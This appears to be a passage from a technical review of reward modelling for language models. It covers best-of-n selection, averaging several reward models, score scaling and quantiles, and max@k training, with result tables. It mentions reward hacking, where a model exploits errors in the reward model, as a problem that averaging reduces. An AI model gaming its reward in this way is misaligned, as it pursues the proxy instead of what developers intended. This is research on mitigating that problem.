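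The comparison with InferenceTimePessimism may be unfair, though. Hsu and colleagues' formula for it leaves out the cutoff that Huang and colleagues calculate for each prompt. Without the cutoff, if the rewards for a prompt run from 0.5 to 1, the best answer never gets more than twice the weight of the worst, whereas the original method can exclude all but the very best answers. If the experiments used the formula as printed, this could explain part of the early levelling off.

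The principle behind the method is also open to doubt, because the Hill estimate uses only proxy scores. Another measure based only on proxy scores, the spread of the highest scores, predicted failures no better than guessing in tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues. Hsu and colleagues add that their Hill estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also use the size of the scores to combine reward models. If each model makes different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for KL-regularised training. If the models are independent and correct on average, the gap between the true reward achieved and what training on perfect scores would achieve shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. However, their worst-case constant is about five billion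 for rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful.

Averaging can't remove errors that the models share. Suppose again that each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test averaging, but they cite experiments by other groups in which it reduced reward hacking, and some in which shared errors remained.

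Averaging reward models' scores requires the models to have comparable scales. If one model's scores run from −20 to 20 and four others' run from 0 to 1, the first largely determines the average. Rescaling one model's scores or transforming them nonlinearly can therefore change the best-of-n winner, but adding a constant to them can't. Averaging each model's quantiles instead would restore invariance to any strictly increasing transformation of a model's scores, and would limit the effect of outliers. If one of five models gives a mediocre answer a score of 1,000, that score adds 200 to the raw average. The average quantile would be only 0.6 if the other four models place the answer at the median. But quantiles would again exaggerate tiny differences between nearly equal answers.

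### Training for the best of k answers

Best-of-n distillation trains a model to give a good answer in one attempt. If users or software will choose among several of its answers, a developer can instead train it to maximize *max@k*, the expected highest reward among k answers. With pass/fail rewards, max@k becomes *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of the k answers passes.

Although picking the best answer uses only the ranking, max@k then averages the winners' scores, which brings the scale back. To see how, suppose that a model writes four answers and k is 2. Bagirov and colleagues look at every pair that contains a given answer, add up the higher score in each pair and divide by the total number of pairs. They use the result as the answer's training reward. Standardising these rewards within the group, as GRPO does, gives:

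| Original scores | Lowest answer | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0.00 | +1.63 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.47 | +1.73 |

Raising the top score from 4 to 10 makes training lower the probability of the second-best answer, even though the ranking hasn't changed. As in ordinary GRPO, adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number cancels out, but nonlinear changes don't.

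Bagirov and colleagues wanted to prevent a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. In their first experiment, training on the share of tests passed improved single attempts but lowered the chance of solving a problem in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model had become more confident, and its answers less varied. They therefore derived a version of max@k training that can reuse each batch of answers for several updates. The table shows the average share of tests passed by a single program and by the best of 128, with ordinary training also reusing each batch:

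| Training | CodeContests, one program | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| Max@k | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

Compared with ordinary training, max@k improved the best of 128 programs by 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points but made single programs worse by 3.1 and 0.5 points. It is therefore useful when something will run the tests and choose among the programs.
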